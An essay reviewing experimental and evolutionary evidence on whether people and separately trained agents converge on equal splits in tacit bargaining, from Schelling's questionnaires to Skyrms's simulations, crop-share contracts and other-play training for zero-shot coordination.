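Fairness could explain these answers, but it had no part in another question Schelling asked. Each person had to divide $100 into two piles, A and B, and would win $100 if a partner divided it the same way. The piles belonged to nobody, so $70 and $30 would have worked just as well if both had chosen it. Of 41 people, 36 made the piles equal. People chose an equal split about as often when they only wanted to match as when they were competing for the money. This fits Schelling's conjecture that a division appeals to bargainers because partners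 with nothing to argue about would choose it.

A different story could easily draw people away from an equal split. In the tax question, 12 of 16 people divided the bill in proportion to the two incomes. In another version of the demand game, one player has lost $16 and the other has found it. The finder wants half as a reward. Each must write down a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. A mediator suggests to both players that the owner take $11 and the finder $5. All eight owners and all seven finders followed the suggestion, although they were free to ignore it.

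These results are weak evidence. Schelling called his respondents an "unscientific sample". Only a few dozen answered his questionnaires, and some of his conclusions rest on about 15 people.

### Matching for money

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested Schelling's ideas in 1994 in controlled experiments that paid people for matching. In one type of game, two players saw the same grid, with two squares and several circles. Each player assigned every circle to a square, trying to match the other's assignment. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that pairs matched at high rates and that players strongly tended to assign each circle to the nearer square. According to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), the 1994 experiments also showed that equality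 stands out to people whatever its effect on their payoffs.

Two years earlier, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had studied how people divide £10, in an experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe in their survey. Each player received four random cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10 and any other combination was worth nothing, so players usually had to pool their cards. Each player then claimed a share, and they had a deal if the claims totalled £10 or less.

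When the players had two aces each, 95% claimed £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, splitting the money in proportion to aces would have given them £7.50 and £2.50. Luck had decided who held the aces, and neither player could earn anything without the other. Even so, only 52% of the players with three aces and 48% of those with one ace claimed £5. A third of the players with one ace claimed £2.50, but only 12% of those with three aces claimed £7.50. Of the players with three aces, 24% claimed £6, perhaps as a compromise.

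If we randomly pair players who have three aces with players who have one, their claims add up to more than £10 at least 17% of the time, because someone who claims £6 or £7.50 meets someone who claims £5. Half was the most popular claim in both positions, but a player with one ace would have earned more on average by claiming £4 than £5, since £4 also leaves room for a partner who claims £6.

### When the players prefer different outcomes

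Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) wanted to know whether people would still follow a label if it favoured one of them. Two players each chose between options called X and Y, and got paid only if they chose the same one. In some games both options paid $5 to each player. In others, one option paid slightly more to the first player and the other paid slightly more to the second. Isoni and colleagues give these results:

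| Payoffs if the players match | Players choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

Two people tossing coins would match half the time, so a difference of ten cents was enough to make people do worse than chance. Greed alone doesn't explain this, because when the difference was ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. When it was $1 or $5, most players chose the option that paid them more, which also leads to mismatches. Crawford and colleagues explained the results with a version of level-k reasoning in which players use labels only to break ties between equally good payoffs.

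Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the games with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. With larger stakes, people followed the label more often when their interests coincided, but not when their interests conflicted.

None of these conflicting games offered an equal split. Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden included one in a 2017 experiment, which Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*. Players chose among three options, which paid 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9, and again they got nothing unless they matched. Compared with either unequal option, the equal one pays one player a unit less and the other player the same. Still, 69% chose it, so a random pair would match on it almost half the time.

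The equal option was also the only one without a mirror image, but being unique wasn't enough to make most people choose it. When that option paid 9 and 8 instead of 9 and 9, it was still unique, but only 5.6% chose it. Two players who both chose it would have been sure of 9 and 8, whereas choosing between the other two options at random would have earned them 4.75 each on average. However, the second player may also have objected to getting only 8.

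An equal split is less attractive when the alternative makes one player better off and nobody worse off. Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2016) had people choose between payoffs of (7, 6) and (6, 6). In both roles, 60% chose (7, 6) and 40% chose (6, 6), so a random pair would match only 52% of the time. Coordinating is hard because one choice is efficient and the other is equal, so both have an obvious rationale.

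A difference between the players can help them coordinate more than a label on the options does. Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which one matched outcome paid 600 points to a player called Row and 200 to the other player, Column, and another paid the reverse. The outcome that favoured Row came up in 19% of cases. The figure was 62% when Row chose first, even though Column didn't learn what Row had chosen, and 63% when Row could instead end the game with 100 points each, an option Row had no reason to take. It was 96% when Row could send Column a non-binding message.

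Choosing first in secret gives both players a way to tell who should get more, even though it gives Row no power over Column. Such clues can also make coordination harder. Håkan Holm (2000) told Swedish students whether their partner was a man or a woman, and found that both sexes chose their own preferred outcome more often when their partner was a woman. This helps a man and a woman coordinate, but it makes two women more likely to clash. People's attitudes to gender may also explain some of the effect.

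### Claiming objects on a table

The X and Y games don't feel much like bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, designed a game that did, based on the squares and circles of 1994. Two players saw a square grid, called a bargaining table, with one base for each player, on opposite sides. Discs worth stated amounts of money lay on the table, and each player secretly claimed as many as they liked. Both players kept what they had claimed unless they had both claimed any of the same discs, in which case both got nothing. Each person played 24 games without learning any of the results.

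In some games one disc lay nearer to each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, the discs lay in the middle column, equally far from both bases. The next table gives the results for games with two discs. The last two columns show what share of the available money the players would earn on average:

| Values of the discs | Left / right players claiming the nearer disc | Money earned, one disc near each base | Money earned, discs in the middle |
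|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | not reported | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 76% / 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 66% / 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 66% / 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness still helped when the discs were worth £6 and £5, although less than when they were worth the same. This is a better result than Crawford and colleagues got with a difference of ten cents. Closeness helped a little at £8 and £3, but at £10 and £1 its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In games with four or eight discs, players also earned considerably more when the layout suggested a division.

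Closeness still helped players coordinate when their interests conflicted, but the label "X" did not. One plausible reason is that closeness links a particular player to a particular object, whereas "X" only names an outcome, and each player must then work out who gains from it. A disc next to your base looks like yours, and Isoni and colleagues suggest that such links remind people of ownership. Players in this game also claim the things they want, as people do in ordinary bargaining, instead of choosing between two complete sets of payoffs.

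In the unequal games, one player must end up with less, and the players disagree about which outcome is better. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated these two difficulties with what they called the pizza night game. A husband and wife want to meet for dinner at one of two pizza restaurants but can't communicate. She will enjoy the meal more than he will at either one, so the outcome is bound to be unequal, but they have no reason to disagree about where to go.

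In the experiment, pairs playing this kind of game agreed more often than pairs who wanted different outcomes, even when the payoffs were as unequal as £17 and £4, but less often than pairs with equal payoffs. Inequality therefore reduces agreement somewhat, but disagreement about who should get more causes most of the reduction. Agents dividing resources face both problems.

Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had teams of two play some of the table games and some of the X and Y games against other teams. Teams followed the clues more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal.

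### Claiming half when you could claim everything

In the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game, offers often average 40% to 50% of the money, and half is often the most common offer. Responders often reject offers below 20%. Isoni and colleagues think focal points may contribute to these results, but so may a taste for equality or a social norm.

In their 2025 paper, Isoni and colleagues tried to separate team reasoning from more individual ways of thinking. They had run the experiment at the same time as the 2013 one, using the same 24 layouts and a different group of 100 people at the University of East Anglia. They changed only one rule, so that each disc counted separately. A player received every disc that only they had claimed, and if both players claimed the same disc, only that disc was lost.

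The change means that a player never does worse by claiming everything. Suppose the discs are worth £6 and £5, and B claims only the £5 disc. A gets £6 whether A claims the £6 disc or both discs, but B gets £5 in the first case and nothing in the second. If B doesn't claim the £5 disc, A gains by claiming it. But if both players claim both discs, both get nothing. A level-k player above level 0 would claim everything, whatever they thought naive players did. Two team reasoners would each leave about half for the other.

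The share of people who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63% depending on the layout, and was a majority in only four of the 24 games. Forty-one people claimed everything in more than half of their games, and another 45 usually claimed one side of the most equal division that used all the discs. Only 27 people stuck to one of these two strategies throughout, so most were capable of more than one approach.

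When each base had a £5 disc near it, 51 people claimed £5 and 49 claimed £10. The earnings imply that about 85% of those who claimed £5 chose the nearer disc. But across all the games, layouts with a clue raised average earnings only from 39.6% to 43.4% of the available money, because so many people ignored the clue and claimed everything.

Isoni and colleagues think a dislike of inequality doesn't explain the restraint, because it should sometimes have the opposite effect. Suppose the discs are worth £8 and £3, and you expect your partner to claim the £8 disc. If you claim only the £3 disc, you end up £5 behind. If you claim both, you still get £3 but your partner gets nothing, so the gap shrinks to £3. Someone who strongly disliked being behind would claim both. But someone who simply didn't want to destroy a partner's earnings would claim only the £3 disc, even without team reasoning.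 The results are therefore good evidence that many people hold back, but weaker evidence of their reasons.

This experiment resembles acausal trade more closely than the others. In most bargaining games, the experimenter pays out any compatible claims, so the players only have to settle on a division. Here they also had to decide whether to leave anything for the other player, and nobody could punish them for taking too much. But the temptation to take too much was weaker than in the two-region trade, because a player who held back lost nothing if the partner claimed the rest.

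### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui suspected that most experiments exaggerate conflict by telling both players exactly what each will get. Real bargainers are often less sure, so they might follow clues more readily. In the 2019 experiment, they tested this with discs that could be worth different amounts to the two players. In one game, each player valued one disc at £10 and the other at £11. Some players knew all the values, some knew only their own, and some knew only that one disc was worth £10 to them and the other £11, but not which.

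A player who knows only their own values can't tell whether the partner wants the same disc. If each player takes the disc nearer to them, they never clash and earn £10.50 each on average. If each claims the disc they value more, they clash half the time and average £5.50. Knowing their own values therefore doesn't help the players coordinate, and both would do better to ignore those values.

Players who knew only their own values coordinated no better than players who knew that they wanted different things, and perhaps worse. Closeness helped more when neither player knew which disc they preferred, but still less than when both discs had the same known value. Distant traders would mostly be like the players who knew only their own values, since each trader knows its own goals far better than its partner's.

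### Equal chances or equal money?

Alvin Roth, Michael Malouf and Keith Murnighan ran experiments in which two kinds of equality conflicted. Two players bargained over 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes were different. If the players didn't agree in time, both got nothing. Isoni and colleagues also survey these experiments.

Suppose A's prize is $20 and B's is $5. If they take 50 points each, they have equal chances of winning, but A can expect $10 on average and B only $2.50. If A takes 20 points and B takes 80, each can expect $4. Both divisions use all the points, and each is equal by one measure.

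Nash's solution is 50/50 whatever the prizes are. Each player either wins their own prize or doesn't, so a 60% chance of winning is worth twice as much to them as a 30% chance, however they feel about risk. The size of the prize affects only the scale of a player's utility, and Nash's solution doesn't depend on that scale.

Players were less consistent. In 1979, Roth and Malouf found that 50/50 was particularly common when each player knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised the money they could expect. Roth and Murnighan (1982) then varied which players knew both prizes. Together, the two experiments give this pattern:

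| Who knows both prizes | Where agreements tended |
|---|---|
| Neither player | Equal chances |
| Only the player with the larger prize | Equal chances |
| Only the player with the smaller prize | Equal expected money |
| Both players | Equal expected money |

The outcome depended on whether the player with the smaller prize knew that the prizes differed. That player has the most to gain from equal expected money, but can't ask for it without knowing that the other prize is larger. The player with the larger prize has no reason to mention the difference. When people were aware of both standards, they tended to compromise between them.

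Even when the payoffs were common knowledge, 16.7% of Roth and Murnighan's pairs failed to agree, according to Isoni and colleagues. These players had 12 minutes to make proposals and could send written messages, which an experimenter checked before passing them on.

Players who can't send messages face the same two standards with fewer ways to reconcile them. In the example, if A claims 50 points and B claims 80, the claims total 130 and both get nothing. If A claims 20 and B claims 50, 30 points go unclaimed. Compromising is risky too, because neither player can see whether the other has also compromised. We therefore can't infer much about silent bargaining from the agreement rates in these experiments. The effect of information is more likely to carry over, since players can't apply a standard without the facts it requires. But each silent player must also guess what the other knows.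 If A knows both prizes and thinks B knows only B's own, A should expect B to claim 50 points.

### When an equal split wastes money

Schelling thought we could also learn about ordinary bargaining from experiments without communication. If talks end at a fixed deadline, the last moment is a silent demand game, so neither player should settle earlier for less than they expect to get then. In their 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues gave pairs 90 seconds to bargain over the discs on a table. Players could see each other's claims on screen, change their own at any time and tick a box to accept. One group of 144 students each played 18 games, and another group of 168 each played six of those games and 12 others.

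Some sets of discs could be split equally only by leaving one disc unclaimed. The next table shows how the 84 pairs in the second group divided the discs when these were equally far from both bases:

| Discs | Most equal division that uses every disc | Chose that division | Left a disc to get equal amounts | No money earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5, £5 | £5 and £5 | 100% | not needed | 0% |
| £5, £1, £5 | £6 and £5 | 87% | 10% | 2% |
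| £4, £2, £4 | £6 and £4 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| £4, £3, £4 | £7 and £4 | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| £5, £5, £5 | £10 and £5 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| £8, £3 | £8 and £3 | 77% | impossible | 21% |

When pairs could split the money equally without giving any up, every pair did. In the games with two £5 discs, more than 85% of pairs agreed within ten seconds. When an equal split meant giving up some of the money, most pairs chose an unequal one, but more pairs failed to agree as the inequality grew. Most agreements in the unequal games came either in the first 30 seconds, when one player gave way early, or in the last ten, when both had held out until the deadline.

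People could find the equal division here without using closeness, but closeness sometimes decided who got the larger share. With a £6 disc near one base and a £5 disc near the other, 58% of pairs in the first group each took the nearer disc, while 39% did the reverse. In the second group, the figures were 69% and 27%. Closeness had no clear effect when the discs were worth £8 and £3. People also did not accept more inequality than they had to. In three games, following the layout would have led to a division such as £8 and £3, when a more equal one would also have used every disc. None of the 72 pairs followed the layout.

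Some players may have accepted the smaller share because they expected to do better in another game. The researchers tried to prevent turn-taking by drawing each opponent from a group of four without revealing who it was, but they acknowledge that people may have bargained less aggressively than they would have in a single game.

When people can't communicate, they may accept more waste to keep things simple. In *Real-time tacit bargaining, payoff focality, and coordination complexity*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017) had pairs claim valuable assets continuously for four minutes without exchanging messages. In one game, the first asset was worth 8 to player 1 and 20 to player 2, and the second was worth 6 to player 1 and 8 to player 2. If player 1 held the first asset throughout and player 2 held the second, each would average 8.

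They could both average 10 with a more complicated arrangement. For half the time, player 1 would hold both assets, earning 14 while player 2 earned nothing. For the other half, player 1 would hold only the second asset, earning 6, while player 2 earned 20 from the first. Luhan and colleagues predicted that no pair would settle for 8 each, since both players could do better, but in games like this many pairs chose the simple arrangement. To use the more complicated one, a pair had to agree on when to switch as well as how much each should earn, and many schedules were possible. Distant agents could face the same difficulty if dividing the gains from a trade equally required a precise sequence of actions.

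### From students to strangers

All these people had a lot in common before the experiments began. In another of Schelling's questions, people had to meet a partner in New York City without agreeing on a place or time beforehand. An absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling noted that the choice of station might reflect where his respondents lived, New Haven, Connecticut. The station was an obvious place to meet for people who usually arrived in New York by train. A visitor from another country who knew the same map might have chosen somewhere else.

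The experimenters also supplied much of what distant agents would have to work out for themselves. Each player knew that the other existed and had the same instructions. Players usually knew what each outcome would pay, in a currency they both used. When every pair split two £5 discs equally, nobody had to work out whether £5 was worth as much to one player as to the other.

People can also predict each other by consulting their own reactions. If I feel uncomfortable claiming $70, I can guess that another person would too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the preference for half would remain between minds with different feelings about fairness. Schelling's question about the two piles helps because nobody's earnings depended on making them equal. But his respondents had presumably been dividing things in half since childhood, so we still can't tell whether the arithmetic alone would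 lead someone without that habit to the same answer.

The failures may be more informative. Crawford and colleagues' players knew that X stood out and could coordinate on it when their interests coincided. But when their payoffs differed by ten cents, they matched less often than if they had tossed coins. Strangers with less in common therefore shouldn't assume that a clue will settle a conflict just because both can see it. Still, agents who reasoned more carefully, or more alike, might avoid these mistakes.

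Some clues would also lead to a different result in a trade. People reach a deal if each takes what is nearest to them on the bargaining table, but agents who followed that rule in the two-region trade would each keep their own region and not trade.

Roth and Malouf's players who knew only their own prizes were perhaps the closest to strangers, in that neither knew how much winning was worth to the other. They couldn't compare their expected gains, but they could count points, and they often took 50 each. This suggests that people can agree on equal amounts of a resource when they can't compare what it is worth to them. However, the experimenters had told both players from the start that they were dividing points.

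## Do populations with different histories settle on the same division?

People who claim half may be following a habit they learned as children. A population could acquire that habit without anyone reasoning about symmetry if its members just copied the claims that earned more. If this process nearly always ended at half, strangers could expect each other to claim half without knowing how the other reasons.

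The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a well-known model of this kind in the 1990s. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes the model as a large population whose members meet in random pairs and divide a cake by the rules of the demand game. Each member always makes the same claim, either 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the cake, and claims that earn more cake become more common in the next generation. The generations can be parents and offspring, or people who imitate whoever is doing well.

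### A stable population in which nobody claims half

If everyone claims half, newcomers who claim 1/3 or 2/3 earn less than everyone else, so neither claim can spread. No other single claim is as hard to displace when a whole population makes it.

But a mixture of claims can be stable too. Suppose half the population is modest and claims 1/3, while half is greedy and claims 2/3. Modest members always get their 1/3. Greedy members get 2/3 when they meet a modest partner and nothing when they meet another greedy one, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who claims 1/2 gets it from modest partners but gets nothing from greedy ones, for an average of 1/4, so equal division cannot spread. If greedy members become more common, they meet each other more often and get less than modest ones, so their numbers fall again. No member can do better by switching, even though a third of the cake is wasted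 on average.

The outcome depends on the population's starting mix of claims. If half of the members claim 1/3, a sixth claim 1/2 and a third claim 2/3, members receive 1/3 on average whichever claim they make. Replacing a few of those who claim 2/3 with people who claim 1/2 moves the population towards equal division, and the opposite change moves it towards a mixture of people who claim 1/3 and people who claim 2/3.

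Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran 100,000 simulations of players dividing ten dimes, each from a random starting population. In 62% of them, everyone ended up claiming half. Dividing the money more or less finely changed this figure only slightly, to between 57% and 63%.

### When like meets like

Skyrms got a much stronger result by assuming that members are more likely than chance to meet others who make the same claim. If a fraction p of the population makes some claim, a member who makes it meets another who does with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the strength of this tendency. When e is 0.2 or more, almost every starting population ends with everyone claiming half.

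If a few people who claim half join the mixture of greedy and modest members, they now meet each other with a probability of about e, even though they are rare. Greedy members also meet each other more often, so the mixture shifts until a greedy member again has a 1/2 chance of meeting a modest partner. The newcomers have the same chance of meeting a modest partner, so they average 1/4 + e/2, which is more than the 1/3 that the other members average if e is above 1/6. When e is 0.2, the newcomers average 0.35, and equal division spreads.

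D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny asked why people with the same strategy should tend to meet each other. Relatives may share a disposition and live near each other, but Skyrms also wanted his model to cover people who choose their claims rationally. In a population of modest people, a rational newcomer would claim 2/3 instead of copying them. People who claim half gain by finding each other, but greedy people gain by avoiding each other, and modest people do equally well whomever they meet.

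When D'Arms and colleagues let only those who claimed half seek each other out, the mixture of greedy and modest members became stable again. When greedy members could avoid each other equally well, about 67% more of the starting populations ended in that mixture. A penalty for being choosy about partners raised the number by roughly another 13%.

Alexander and Skyrms's model of neighbours needs no such assumption about who seeks out whom. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player divided ten dimes with each of the eight surrounding players and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more. The table compares the results with those for random partners, as shares of 100 units:

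| Final state of the population | Random partners | Fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims 50 | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| Some claim 40, others 60 | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Some claim 30, others 70 | 8.8% | none |
| Some claim 20, others 80 | 1.5% | none |

When each player got a new random set of neighbours every generation, only about 69% of the simulations ended in an equal split. Keeping the same neighbours therefore matters more than the copying rule.

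A small patch of players who claim half tends to grow because those inside it deal only with each other. Each earns five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A player just outside the patch who claims six dimes can earn at most 30, because three neighbours belong to the patch and reject that claim. Players at the edge therefore copy those inside the patch. They may briefly copy a player who claims nine dimes instead, since that player can earn 45 from five neighbours who claim no more than one. But the players who switch to nine then clash with each other, and the patch recovers.

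*Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* (2000) replied to D'Arms and colleagues with another spatial model. Interaction between neighbours explains where the correlation comes from, but it doesn't answer the objection that rational people may do something other than imitate.

### Learning from past claims

The economist Peyton Young modelled people who respond to their experience instead of copying successful players. In *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), players look at a sample of past claims and make the claim that would have earned the most against them. Occasionally they make a mistake and claim something else. Most mistakes change nothing, but a run of them can lead other players to believe that the custom has changed.

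Suppose two groups, A and B, can claim 30, 50 or 70 units, and have settled on 70 for A and 30 for B. Some members of B then claim 50 by mistake. If a member of A has met this claim in a fraction f of the sampled cases, claiming 70 earns 70(1 − f) on average and claiming 50 earns 50, so that member switches to 50 once f exceeds about 29%. An equal split is harder to dislodge. Members of one group must claim 70 by mistake in more than 40% of the sampled cases before members of the other group earn less by claiming 50 than by claiming 30. Every other way of shifting either division takes more mistakes.

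An equal split is therefore harder to upset than an unequal one. When mistakes are rare, a change becomes much less likely with each additional mistake it requires. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time near one division. That division is an equal split if the two sides value shares in the same way and draw on equally large samples of past claims. Otherwise it is a version of Nash's solution, which favours the side that is less averse to risk or has the larger sample. As in Nash's smoothed game, the side with the larger claim gives way sooner.

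The weakness of the result is that reaching an equal split can take a long time. Alexander and Skyrms considered a population of 10,000 in which two-thirds claim four dimes and one-third claim six. It would start moving towards an equal split only if 1,334 of the players who claim six tried claiming five at the same time. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated only ten players, who made a random claim 10% of the time. When each player remembered their last 13 opponents, escaping a state of constant clashes took over 100,000 rounds on average. When they remembered 18, it took about a million.

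Changing how players learn or make mistakes can also change the result. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, assumed that people depart from custom only in ways that would benefit them if enough others joined in, and found that a different division may then be the most stable. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, pointed out that a player might gain by predicting what an ordinary learner is about to claim and responding to that.

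Responsive players, who adjust their claims to their partner, can also undermine an equal split. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) studies populations that contain both responsive players and obstinate ones, who fix a claim. Suppose that 60% of a population would accept whatever the partner leaves, and the rest claim 50 out of 100. A newcomer who always claims 90 averages 54, while everyone else was getting 50. As long as everyone else claims half, responsive players earn as much as anybody, so nothing keeps their share of the population below the level at which a greedy claim earns more than an equal one.

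### What visible labels change

In a population without visible group differences, people who expect unequal shares often clash because nobody knows who should get more. A visible difference between two groups solves that problem and so makes inequality easier to sustain.

Suppose blue-eyed people claim 70 from brown-eyed people, who claim 30, while people with the same eye colour split equally. As with a 70/30 split between two players, nobody can gain by changing their claim alone, and nothing is wasted. The two groups therefore have no efficiency reason to abandon the custom, whereas a population of greedy and modest claimants without labels would waste part of the total.

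Axtell, Epstein and Young gave their players labels, such as eye color, that at first had no connection with anybody's strength, needs or claims. If blue-eyed people happened to get more in a few meetings, everyone could come to expect the same next time, and these expectations then sustained themselves. An equal custom was still the most stable in the very long run, but unequal customs could last for immense periods. The time needed to escape one grew exponentially with both the size of the population and the length of its members' memories.

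Group labels can come to affect how people divide things even if only a few people differ in a relevant way. LaCroix and O'Connor (2020), in *Power by Association*, noted that earlier models gave every member of a group the same power. Theirs let power vary within a group, and people who were not weak themselves could still end up with less because of their group. A label may therefore affect a person's share even when it is no guide to that person's own bargaining position.

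### Conventions among equally placed students

*On the Origin of Convention* (Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that tested whether groups of people would develop such customs. It involved 172 students at Texas A&M University in 14 sessions, most with 45 or 70 rounds. In each round, every student was paired with a random, anonymous partner and claimed 40, 50 or 60 cents of a dollar. The partners earned what they claimed only if their claims added up to exactly a dollar. The students could not talk, and each learned only the result of their own pairing.

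In some sessions, seven people were always "row" players and seven were always "column" players, though these labels didn't affect the payoffs. In other sessions, eight people played without these labels. The researchers also varied what happened after a mismatch. In one version both players got nothing, while in the other, anyone who had claimed 60 still got 30 cents.

| Version of the game | Sessions | Behaviour by the end |
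|---|---|---|
| No safe claim, two named groups | 2 | Everyone claimed 50 |
| Safe claim of 60, one group | 4 | Nobody claimed 50, and about three-quarters claimed 60 |
| Safe claim of 60, two named groups | 8 | Five settled on a 60/40 convention, three on none |

The equal split was just as efficient and symmetric in games with a safe claim as in games without one. But when the safe claim guarantees 30 cents, claiming 50 earns more on average only if more than 60% of partners also claim 50. In the four sessions without named groups, people claimed 50 at most a quarter of the time in the first five rounds, and the claim then disappeared in every session. They ended up with about 35 cents a round, though they could all have had 50.

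In the five sessions that settled on a 60/40 convention, members of the favoured group earned 6 to 14 cents a round more than the others. The starting behaviour predicted which group would earn more. Van Huyck and colleagues took this as support for a theory in which conventions grow out of experience, although their simple model often mispredicted the path of play. The column players were the favoured group every time. If chance alone had determined which group was favoured, it would have been the same group in all five sessions only one time in 16, so the names may not have been as neutral as they looked.

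The players' safe option resembles a distant trader's ability to keep its own region. However, in the two-region trade, a trader that would accept an equal split can also safely keep its 100 units. In the experiment, only the greedy claim was safe, which gave people an unusually strong reason to avoid claiming half.

### Ultimatum offers and shares of the harvest

Human societies have had much longer to develop different customs. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reported ultimatum-game results from 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, and responders almost always accepted low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often turned down offers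 of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there obliges the recipient to reciprocate.

Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together, which suggests that people bring the rules of everyday life into the game. The low average offers in some societies show that people don't all treat half as the obvious offer. But they don't show that two Machiguenga players would claim unequal shares in the demand game, where players make their claims without communicating. In the ultimatum game, the proposer moves first and can exploit a responder who will accept very little.

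The philosopher Elliott Wagner notes that standard bargaining models treat the resource as a windfall. Farmers who share a crop have to produce it first. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 contracts from a 1995 Illinois survey. Each contract gave the landlord and the tenant fixed shares of the harvest. In northern Illinois, 94.8% of contracts gave the tenant half. In the south, 14% did, while 31% gave the tenant three-fifths and 53.5% gave two-thirds.

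Land in the south is less productive on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn the same amount, but this explains only part of the pattern. Within a single county, the best farms could yield nearly twice as much per acre as the worst, yet northern landlords and tenants used the same 50/50 contract on almost all of them. A tenant who does the same work on a farm with twice the crop earns twice as much from a half share, and the companion paper *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* reports that tenants on better land did earn considerably more. Many southern tenants also got a larger share than northern tenants on land of the same quality.

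Young and Burke explain this with a model in which people weigh their expected income against local practice and the appeal of simple fractions. It predicts patches of nearly uniform contracts with sharp boundaries between them. People seem to favor simple fractions, since over 90% of the Illinois contracts gave the tenant either half or two-thirds. In a similar survey in West Bengal in the mid-1970s, about two-thirds of the paddy contracts were 50/50. When conditions push people away from half, they apparently jump to the next simple fraction instead of adjusting the share by a few percentage points.

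These customs would clash if people applied them outside their own area. If a northern landlord claims half the crop and a southern tenant claims two-thirds, their claims add up to seven-sixths of it. Yet these two live in the same state, know the same fractions and, unlike distant agents, can learn about each other's customs.

### Strangers from unrelated populations

Human societies also share a biology and a long history of contact, so equal splits in several societies are not independent evidence. The students in Texas who claimed half from the start may have brought the custom with them. The models are better evidence about agents with unrelated origins because each simulation starts afresh.

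Suppose two civilisations each developed like one of Alexander and Skyrms's populations with random partners, and one member of each now claims a share of 100 units. Using their results, both claim half about 39% of the time, since each has a 62% chance of coming from a population that does so. Their claims add up to more than 100 about 24% of the time. This is a poor rate of agreement, but half is still the best claim against such a stranger:

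| Claim | Chance that it fits the stranger's claim | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94% | 37.5 |
| 50 | 85% | 42.3 |
| 60 | 22% | 13.5 |

Claiming half does well because it is compatible with any claim of half or less. Two civilisations whose members had bargained mainly with neighbours would almost certainly both claim half. These figures are based on the assumption that every mixture of starting claims is equally likely, but nobody knows how bargaining begins in other civilisations. They also don't account for labels such as eye colour. Members of a population divided by eye colour might have one rule for their own group and another for everyone else, and it isn't obvious which they would apply to a stranger whose body has no such feature.

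Shared selection pressures can give A some reason to predict that B will claim half, but they don't make B's decision depend on A's in the way that superrationality requires. If two populations learned to split equally for similar reasons, A's decision to abandon that habit today need not be evidence that B will do the same. The prediction helps A choose its terms, but A still needs a separate reason to deliver B's share when it could keep everything.

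## Do separately built artificial agents find the same division?

Researchers can train two groups of software agents with no contact between them and then pair an agent from one group with an agent from the other, an experiment nobody could run on human societies. Machine-learning researchers call the pair's task zero-shot coordination because the agents get no practice together.

The usual way to train cooperative agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and learns to repeat whatever earns more. In the game with three buttons, two worth 10 and one worth 9, self-play usually settles on one of the 10s, but which one depends on chance early in training. The copies then earn 10 every time they play each other. A second group trained separately has an even chance of settling on the other 10, so agents from the two groups earn only 5 on average when paired, and neither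 group's training scores would show this.

### Training against arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. While two copies practise, the training program randomly relabels interchangeable options for one of them. It searches for the policy π with the highest average value of J(π, φ(π)), where J is the pair's expected payoff and φ is a random relabelling. In the button game, φ swaps the two 10s half the time, so a policy of pressing one particular 10 earns 5 on average. Pressing the 9 always earns 9, so other-play leads the copies to press the 9, as two team reasoners would.

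Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Their agents played better with partners they had not trained with, including people.

The same idea favours half in the demand game if the program treats the players as interchangeable. Suppose two agents try to maximise their combined payoff from 100 units, so that 70/30 and 50/50 are equally good. If they aim for a 70/30 split and each independently claims 70 or 30 with equal probability, their claims add up to 100 half the time. A quarter of the time both claim 70 and get nothing, and a quarter of the time both claim 30 and get a total of 60. Their average total is 65, whereas two agents that always claim 50 get 100. Training thus leads agents to the conclusion that Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's consultants reached by argument.

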